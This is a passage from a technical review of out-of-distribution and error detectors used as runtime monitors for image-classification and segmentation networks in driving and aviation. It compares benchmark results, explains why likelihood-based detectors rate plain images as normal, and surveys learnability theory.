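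The scope is specific to each network. Retraining a network changes which inputs it gets wrong, and therefore which alarms are justified. Whether an input is OOD, however, depends only on the task and the training data, so two networks trained on the same images have the same OOD inputs, even if one makes ten times as many mistakes.

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers do not always occur together. A network may give the right answer for an unfamiliar input, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm then makes the system stop or slow down unnecessarily. It may also give the wrong answer for a familiar input, and an OOD detector then misses the error. When the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, only missed errors can occur, because the network has no correct answer to give for those inputs.

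The limits of the training distribution are also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a CIFAR-10 classifier step by step. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4, so any cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar brightness would be arbitrary. Asking people to pick out the strange images does not solve this, because images that people find difficult are not always difficult for a network. A wrong answer is much easier to define if someone has labelled the image.

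A perfect detector of wrong answers is still unrealistic, because in a task with two classes, anyone who had such a detector could build a perfect classifier by switching the network's answer at every alarm.

### The scores compared

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar data. Guérin and colleagues paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with changed conditions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial changes. They ran each of six detectors on all 27 pairings with two types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 tests per detector.

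None of the detectors needs examples of anomalies. In the table, z stands for the network's class scores, p for the softmax values and h for the activations of the last hidden layer.

| Detector | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pᵢ |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zᵢ) |
| ReAct with softmax | 1 − max pᵢ, after replacing each hⱼ by min(hⱼ, c) |
| ReAct with energy | −log Σ exp(zᵢ), after the same replacement |
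| Mahalanobis distance | the smallest (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) over all classes k |
| Box monitor | alarm if h lies outside every box of the predicted class |

The energy score reflects the overall size of the class scores, which softmax discards. Class scores of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a highest softmax value of 0.987, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, but their energies are about −10.0 and −5.0. Familiar images tend to produce larger class scores and therefore lower energies, so the second input's higher energy marks it as more unusual.

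Some unfamiliar images produce a few very large activations, which can raise the class scores and make the network look confident. To counter this, ReAct caps every activation at a limit c and then recalculates the scores. The Mahalanobis distance is the covariance-based distance from the first section.

Except for the box monitor, these detectors need a threshold. Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F₁ score,

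F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which requires knowing the right answers in the test. The results therefore show each detector with a better threshold than an engineer could count on finding.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The researchers could simulate a perfect OOD detector without building one because they knew which dataset each image came from. They raised an alarm for every unfamiliar image and for no familiar one, then compared the alarms with the network's errors.

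Suppose that a test contains 10,000 familiar images, on which the network is 95% accurate, and 10,000 altered ones, on which it is 80% accurate:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, no alarm | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Altered images, alarm | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All images | 17,500 | 2,500 | 20,000 |

The detector catches 2,000 of the 2,500 errors, a recall of 80%. Of its 10,000 alarms, 8,000 are for images that the network got right, so its precision is 20%. For detecting OOD images, its recall and precision are both 100%.

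In the real experiments, the perfect detector did best with new classes, but its median recall for them was still below 0.93. It missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the 18 tests with new classes. Recall was even lower with changed conditions and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for new classes, where the network is always wrong, and considerably lower for the other inputs.

The recall for new classes follows directly from the network's accuracy. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and new-class images and the network's accuracy on the familiar ones is a, a perfect OOD detector has a recall of

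1 / (2 − a)

An accuracy of 93% gives a recall of 0.93, and an accuracy of 73% gives 0.79. The pretrained networks in these experiments had accuracies in about that range, so the finding partly reflects how often they failed on ordinary images. The exact figure would change with the mixture of images in the test.

### Comparing real detectors

Guérin and colleagues then compared the six real detectors in pairs, using a statistical test across all 54 cases. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for detecting wrong answers, but it did not stand out for detecting unfamiliar images. This is probably because it also flags familiar images near the edge of their class, which the network often misclassifies. Those alarms count as false in an OOD test. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for detecting wrong answers.

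A related experiment tested the effect of leaving misclassified training images out when setting up a detector. The researchers' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, and a single one can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving them out raised the box monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain is small but consistent across the tests, and it supports Henzinger and colleagues' earlier decision to exclude such images from the original box monitor. Even with them excluded, the monitor missed nearly a quarter of the errors, and about a third of its alarms were unnecessary.

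Choosing a threshold is also difficult in practice. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) at first chose thresholds by their F₁ score on one set of images and tested them on another. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when the network is wrong on most of the images used to choose the threshold. If it is wrong on 80% of them, a detector that rejects everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F₁ of 0.89. As one remedy, they tried choosing thresholds by the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers accepted, which is zero for a detector that rejects everything.

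### Detectors designed for wrong answers

Some later detectors are designed specifically to catch wrong answers. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) describes one with three parts. The main network classifies an image, a generator produces a new image from the network's activations, and a small trained monitor takes both images and the activations as input. The generator should reproduce images well when the network classifies them correctly and badly when it doesn't, so a mismatch between the original and generated images indicates an error.

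The designers made training examples by blurring, brightening, rotating or adding noise to CIFAR-10 images until the network failed. They also included the network's ordinary mistakes. Every example is therefore a real error by this network. But the designers chose the alterations, so the main uncertainty about FACER, how it handles conditions that nobody thought to include, also applies to this detector.

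Engineers working on aircraft that use cameras to land have also adopted the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors and defines a network's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This definition suits tasks such as estimating a runway's position, where no output is exactly right.

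*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense. It counts an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features its output normally relies on. A detector can check for these features without access to the right answer, and could discard a confident output even when the image looks normal. Missing features are a reason to distrust an answer, but the answer may still be correct.

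### The Henriksson evaluations

A group of Swedish researchers from industry and universities has tested detectors, which they call supervisors, in a series of studies aimed at car safety. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed a common set of datasets and seven measures, because developers usually tested their own detectors on their own examples.

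One measure connects the two targets. It starts with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counts every answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong. The supervisor then rejects the most unusual images until the network is as accurate on the remaining ones as it was on familiar images alone. The coverage is the share of images that remain, which would be 50% if the supervisor removed exactly the unfamiliar ones.

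With a CIFAR-10 network that had 91.9% accuracy and Tiny ImageNet as unfamiliar data, a softmax threshold left only 23%. Its AUROC was 0.857, and its recall at a 5% false alarm rate was 28%. The network misclassified some of the images with the lowest anomaly scores, so no threshold could have removed all the errors.

In the same study, a variational autoencoder perfectly separated simulated sunny motorway images from foggy ones and from city streets, with an AUROC of 1 in both cases. The test had no main network, so it cannot show whether a driving system would have failed in the fog or the city. Each unfamiliar set also contained fewer than 800 simulated images.

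### Network accuracy and detection

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tested whether better networks automatically have better detectors, which would let engineers work on accuracy alone. They saved two types of network after every tenth round of training and measured the detectors each time, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. They used both the softmax threshold and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class whose probability rises as the network's outputs depart from the usual pattern for a class.

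They found an almost linear relationship between the network's accuracy and the detector's AUROC. The table shows the most accurate version from each of six training runs:

| Network and training | Accuracy | Softmax, AUROC | OpenMax, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| VGG16, with altered images | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16, with altered images and changing learning rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 |
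| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet, with altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet, with altered images and changing learning rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 |

The third row breaks the pattern because the most accurate VGG16 had worse detectors than a slightly less accurate one. Henriksson and colleagues also noticed that the most accurate versions let through more of the hardest anomalies, those that the supervisor accepts even when it is strict enough to reject 95% of normal images. They suggest that these networks had begun to overfit their training images and had become overconfident on everything else. Some classes occur in both datasets, so a few of the "anomalies" were familiar objects.

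The extended study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021), weakened the rule further. It covered four networks and added house numbers (SVHN) and random noise as unfamiliar data. The linear trend remained for Tiny ImageNet but was unclear for house numbers, and absent for noise. The softmax threshold had these AUROCs on the most accurate version of each network:

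| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| VGG16 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.330 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.838 |

For VGG16, random noise produced stronger activations than real photographs did, and the detector rated it as more normal. The two more elaborate supervisors did even worse in this case, with AUROCs of about 0.06. Testing on Tiny ImageNet alone would not have revealed this, because the four networks score almost the same on it.

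Small changes to a network also affected detection more than expected. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 points on house numbers. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to test its detector again, even if the network's accuracy has not changed.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a later and much larger study, found that the near-linear rule stops applying above a certain accuracy. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, using eight unfamiliar datasets. All the versions had learned from the large photo collection ImageNet, but by different training methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version. In that range the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and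 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08.

On average, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy rose above that of the standard version. The decline was pronounced for some detectors, including ReAct, and negligible for others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine several training images into one. These methods raise accuracy but compress the network's activations, so the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that rely on distances or statistics of the activations declined less than those that rely on the network's outputs. No detector was best for every training method.

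### Driving data from other places

The most practical of the Swedish studies, *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a detector still recognises errors when a car drives somewhere new. It used three networks that assign a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. All three were trained on Cityscapes, whose street scenes come mainly from German cities. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's class outputs and the usual outputs for the predicted class, and rejected pixels whose distance was too large.

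The researchers measured the quality of the labels by intersection over union (IoU). For each class,

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + wrongly added pixels + missed pixels)

and the risk is 1 − IoU. As an example of a safety requirement, they demanded a risk of at most 15% while keeping at least half of the pixels. These are the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes:

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
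|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The AUROC apparently measures how well the distance separates wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones within each dataset. It was lower on every other dataset than on Cityscapes, where the network made the fewest errors. For the other two networks, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 on BDD100K, not far from chance. One of these had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, so a manufacturer that chose by that score would have picked a network that did worse on all the other datasets. On several datasets, stricter thresholds raised that network's risk because the detector removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

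Part of the drop comes from how the datasets were labeled and recorded, not from the roads. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so a reasonable label can count as an error, and some BDD100K cameras do not face forward. But the researchers also tried 60 thresholds adapted to each image, which they say would be infeasible in a moving car. A fixed threshold would probably do worse.

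A detector that rejects nearly every pixel is useless for repairing the labels, but its rejections can still be informative. Henriksson and colleagues treat a whole dataset as out-of-distribution if no threshold meets the safety requirement. They propose collecting more training data for the places such a dataset covers, or excluding those places from the operational design domain.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

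Guérin and colleagues recommend counting wrong answers partly because it is easy, since researchers can run the network on existing labelled datasets. But this works only for conditions that somebody has already collected labelled images of, so researchers can't count the network's errors under conditions nobody foresaw.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors in general have to rely on a measurable substitute for correctness, because inputs arrive without labels once a system is in use. They add that such a substitute is easier to test, since engineers can check whether a detector recognises artificially altered data but cannot check the network's accuracy on every plausible input. However, passing this test proves less than checking accuracy would. FACER's results showed that a detector can recognise several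 alterations and fail on the next one.

Dang and colleagues, who treat wrong answers as what a monitor should detect, also stress that monitors exist to deal with unforeseen hazards. If engineers had examples of a hazard, they would normally add them to the training data.

The rarity of anomalies is another reason not to judge detectors by errors alone. Suppose that 100 of a million camera frames show an object from a new class, and that the network is 95% accurate on the rest. It makes 49,995 errors on familiar frames and 100 on the new ones. A perfect OOD detector catches only 100 of these 50,095 errors, a recall of 0.2%. A detector that caught every error on familiar frames and missed every new object would have a recall of 99.8%. By this measure the second detector looks almost perfect, although it gives no protection against objects that nobody foresaw. Engineers can also measure errors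 on familiar frames before a car goes on sale.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guérin and colleagues describe the two targets, unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers, as ways of testing a detector, not ways of building one, and they want researchers to include unfamiliar images when counting errors. Reporting recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs would serve both sides, because high recall on one group could then no longer mask low recall on the other.

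A benchmark on recordings of brain activity suggests that the two tasks may need different detectors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares generative methods, which model what normal data look like, with discriminative methods, which learn to tell classes apart. Only the generative methods protected against failures by flagging unfamiliar recordings. The discriminative methods flagged recordings on which the network was uncertain, including familiar ones. Combining the two types of method protected against both kinds of failure.

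### Other recent benchmarks

The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that benchmark results still depend heavily on which images are used as the unfamiliar inputs. It calls for standard datasets and baselines outside image recognition, and finds little work that verifies detectors in safety-critical fields.

Older detectors still do fairly well on the standard tests. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.89 for OpenMax with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ranging from 0.87 for CIFAR-100 to 0.91 for handwritten digits. Several other detectors do well on some datasets and poorly on others. The advantage of the paper's new method is a steadier average, though it does not score highest on every dataset.

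Specialised data reveal problems that do not appear in small standard datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested six methods on photographs of diseased leaves. The best one trains the network further so that familiar and unfamiliar images receive different energy scores, and it did not reduce accuracy on the known diseases. Methods that train the network under explicit constraints became unstable on this moderately large dataset, a problem that earlier papers hardly mention.

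Detectors can be worse at catching an anomaly that looks different from the part of the image the main network relies on, even though it stands out more. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares unexpected marks that resemble that part with marks that do not. For ink marks, a detector that measures the size of the network's activations had an AUROC of 0.82 when the ink looked similar and 0.56 when it looked different. The AUROC of another detector, which estimates how common an image's activations are, fell from 0.81 to 0.56. With colour charts as the unexpected objects, both detectors stayed close to 0.6 either way.

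## Why a detector can rate strange images as normal

Some detectors rate strange inputs as more normal than ordinary ones. FACER did this with grainy images after training on blur, and a softmax threshold did it with random noise. The best-known case is that of generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples. Many of them can also calculate how likely an image is under that distribution, and this likelihood can serve as an anomaly score.

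### House numbers that seem likelier than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. They then compared the likelihoods it gave to new CIFAR-10 images and to images of house numbers from SVHN.

Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers f(x) by reversible steps. Training adjusts these steps so that the lists for training images roughly follow a standard normal distribution, with density p_z. The likelihood of an image is then

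p(x) = p_z(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

where the second factor measures how much the transformation stretches the space around x. This likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Nalisnick and colleagues report it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
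|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A constant image | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model assigned images of house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the photographs it was trained on. A detector that flags images of low likelihood would do worse than chance here.

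Two other kinds of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, gave the same result. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

### Plain images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variation. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they derived an approximation for the difference in average log-likelihood between house numbers and photographs:

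difference ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more the photographs vary in each of the three colour channels. The α values depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the normal distribution. Squares are never negative, so the house-number images get a higher likelihood whatever weights the training produces. The approximation is crude, but Nalisnick and colleagues used it to predict that moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey would raise an image's likelihood, and their test confirmed this.

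Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the effect with a more general formula. If the images come from a distribution q and the model has learned p, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how badly the model fits the images, and the entropy, H(q), measures how varied they are. A detector needs the first, but the likelihood combines the two. The model can fit images of house numbers badly and still give them a high likelihood because they vary so little.

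*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* adds that flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and little about what the training images show. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a plain image fits that pattern even better than a photograph does. An autoencoder such as SelfOracle's can fail for a similar reason, because after learning to rebuild smooth surfaces it may also rebuild an unfamiliar one with little error. The blank side of a white trailer filling the camera's view could therefore get a low anomaly score.

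### Density and probability in 1,000 dimensions

The constant image had the highest likelihood of all, although the model would almost never generate one. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how this is possible. Its log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −500 log 2π − ‖x‖² / 2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where its logarithm is about −919. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 1,000 squared normal values, each with an average of 1, so it is close to 1,000. A typical sample therefore has a log-density of about −1,419, which is 500 units lower, and lies √1000 ≈ 31.6 units from the origin. The distance varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically no sample ever falls near the origin.

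The reason is that, at smaller distances, the loss of volume far outweighs the gain in density. At half the typical distance, the density is higher by a factor of e³⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁶³. But a thin shell at that distance, with its thickness also halved, has only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 1/10³⁰¹.

A detector that flags low density would rate the origin as the most normal point. One remedy, the typicality test, flags any input whose log-density is unusually far from the average in either direction. In this example, log-densities have a standard deviation of about 22, so the test flags the origin, which lies more than 22 standard deviations from the average. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes a related test with two thresholds, which flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the model assigns little probability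 to the region around it.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typicality test is partly arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is tossed 100 times. Typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the test flags a sequence of 100 heads, even though it is more probable than any single sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the "normal" set with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly raise its total probability.

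*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the likelihoods by disturbing each image before the flow processes it. The less an image resembles a stored collection of normal images, the stronger the disturbance. The correction works even if the flow receives meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from comparing images with the stored collection.

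### Small errors in a good model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the models. They consider it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could never produce an image of a house number. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and likelihood would separate the two sets perfectly.

Even a nearly perfect model can rate strange images as more probable than normal ones. Suppose there are a million normal images, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 strange images with a true probability of zero. A model shifts 1% of the total probability to the strange images, spread evenly. Each strange image now has a probability of 1 in a million, while each normal image has 0.99 in a million. The strange images therefore score higher, although the model would generate one only once in a hundred tries.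 If there were only 100 strange images, a shift of 0.01% would be enough.

Training does little to prevent this, because it favors a high likelihood for training images and the shift lowers that likelihood only slightly. In the first case, the average log-likelihood of normal images falls from −13.816 to −13.826. This account fits plain images well, since there are far fewer of them than textured ones. But, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that the two sets do not overlap cannot be tested.

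### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector that reduces a single input to a score can recognise every kind of anomaly, even with a perfect model of normal data. For every such score, the detector does no better than chance on some distribution of anomalies, except in the degenerate case where the score identifies the input completely.

For example, suppose that normal data follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and that the score is the density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now move every point onto the diagonal line through the origin without changing its distance from the origin. Anyone would notice the line in a plot, but the scores have exactly the same distribution as before. The detector's recall therefore equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test also fails because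 it uses the same density.

A score based on distance from the diagonal would detect these points, but it would miss other anomalies. Calling one score better than another requires an assumption about which anomalies matter. The proof does not show that a given detector misses real anomalies. It also covers only decisions about one input at a time, and a detector that examined a hundred of these points together could easily detect the line.

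### The choice of measurements

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a perfect density is still a poor guide, because it depends on how one records the data. Suppose that a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A reading of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the low reading looks more anomalous. Another engineer records z = x⁴ instead, which preserves all the information. Density changes by the rule

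p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / 2x²

The low reading now has density 50 and the high one about 0.6, which reverses their order. If the engineer records z = x², every reading has density 1, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell the readings apart.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with almost any data. If the density is positive everywhere, a reversible transformation can give the points almost any chosen densities. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting data to a standard normal distribution, as Glow does, therefore does not determine which points are anomalous.

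Le Lan and Dinh constructed these transformations to make their point, so the proof does not show that pixel values or network features are a bad choice in practice. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density still has zero density after any such transformation. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest normally distributed noise in the images gives every input a positive density.

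One fix is to divide an image's density by its density under a second, background distribution that represents anomalies. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Lau and colleagues' theory of synthetic anomalies uses the same kind of ratio. But choosing the background distribution means making an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much detection depends on where the anomalies lie. Normal readings follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalous ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal readings flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left flags the highest values and reaches about 0.92, because the anomalies happen to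 lie on the right.

### When detection is learnable

A more hopeful approach is to ask which assumptions would be enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define this precisely. A learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n normal training examples and produces a detector A(S). R is the detector's average error on a mixture of normal and anomalous inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

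average of R(A(S)) − lowest possible R ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration.

Anomaly detection is generally not learnable if normal and anomalous data can overlap. Where they overlap, the best detector accepts everything if anomalies are rare and flags everything if they are common. The training data contain no anomalies, so no algorithm can learn from them how common anomalies are.

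Ruling out overlap is still not enough, because other possible images lie between any two training images, and the training data do not determine whether those are normal. For detectors built from standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the CIFAR-10 format allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of them, so the theorem does not guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for the measures commonly used to evaluate detectors.

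In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested further assumptions and considered a weaker form of learnability, in which the algorithm eventually succeeds but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

| Assumption about normal and anomalous data | Learnable eventually | Learnable with a number of examples known in advance |
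|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex normal region and normal data with a density | Yes | No |

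When a gap wider than τ separates normal inputs from anomalies, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the normal region.

The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If normal data filled a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the gap were 0.1, covering the cube would take more than 10²¹ examples. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which is presumably why detectors work as well as they do. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data have favourable properties that the pessimistic theorems leave out.

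Fang and colleagues conclude that a suitable detector can be expected to catch anomalies that differ clearly from normal data in both content and style. They leave open whether anomalies that resemble normal data are detectable. Many triggering conditions do resemble normal data, including the familiar-looking road sign that sets off an emergency brake.

### Features learned for another task

Distances between raw pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two images are, so a detector usually measures distances between a network's activations, or features. It can then tell strange images from normal ones only if their features are far apart. Li and colleagues argue that training a network to classify does not require it to separate them.

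A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A network may tell a cat from a truck by its fur, ears or legs, which dogs also have. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

According to Li and colleagues, a detector based on features determines whether an input's features are far from the usual ones. A detector based on output scores determines whether the network is uncertain which class to choose. Neither establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, photographs of several familiar objects are normal, but they make a network uncertain. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the normal data, the output scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only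 about 0.6.

To find the best result any detector could get from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

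Differences that would reveal a strange image can also get lost among irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by restricting it to the most informative directions in feature space. But they had to use the anomalies themselves to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others.

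Common remedies did not remove the problem:

- **An extra class for anomalies.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anomalies. It then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** Training on unrelated images improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%.
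- **Measuring disagreement between plausible models.** As the amount of normal data grows, the models agree more and more, although anomalies remain just as possible. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a single trainable layer on fixed features, so it may apply less to ensembles of whole networks, which did well in the driving simulator.

### Pretrained features

One possible fix is for the detector to use features from a network that has learned much more than the task requires. For example, DINOv2 is an image network trained without labels on a very large collection of pictures. It can learn to tell dogs from cats even if the driving task never requires it.

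*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several such networks, using the photo collection ImageNet as normal data. DINOv2 detected anomalies best by a large margin, without further training. Training it to classify the normal images made detection worse on three of four sets of anomalies. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since adapting the features to that task seems to have removed some of what made anomalies stand out.

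*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two very different detectors on 59 combinations of pretrained network and task, covering images and text. One measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all normal data. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small generative model on the features and checks whether the density around an input has its usual shape. With weaker networks, the better detector depended on the dataset. With the strongest networks, both performed well and almost equally.

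ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on a difficult pairing, with CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, using features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This is close to the results of networks fine-tuned with labels. If the scores of normal and anomalous images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches about 72% of anomalies when it wrongly flags 5% of normal images.

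Li and colleagues accept that pretraining helps but find that it improves the features slowly. On a difficult set of new classes, their linear classifier had an error (1 minus AUROC) of more than 5% even with the largest version of DINOv2, and actual detectors did worse.

The benchmarks probably also overstate how well pretrained networks detect anomalies. CIFAR-10 contains cats, trucks and ships, and a network pretrained on a vast image collection has almost certainly learned its features from many pictures of each, even when the detection task treats them as new. A new kind of vehicle that appears on the roads after pretraining would be a harder test.

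### What "unforeseen" can mean

A detector can catch a condition that nobody has listed only if the condition has some general property that the design relies on. A box monitor needs the condition to push at least one neuron outside its recorded range. An autoencoder needs the image to be harder to rebuild than normal ones, and a nearest-neighbour detector needs a gap in feature space. A condition can therefore be "unforeseen" in the sense that engineers did not foresee the particular object or situation, but their design still assumes something about it.

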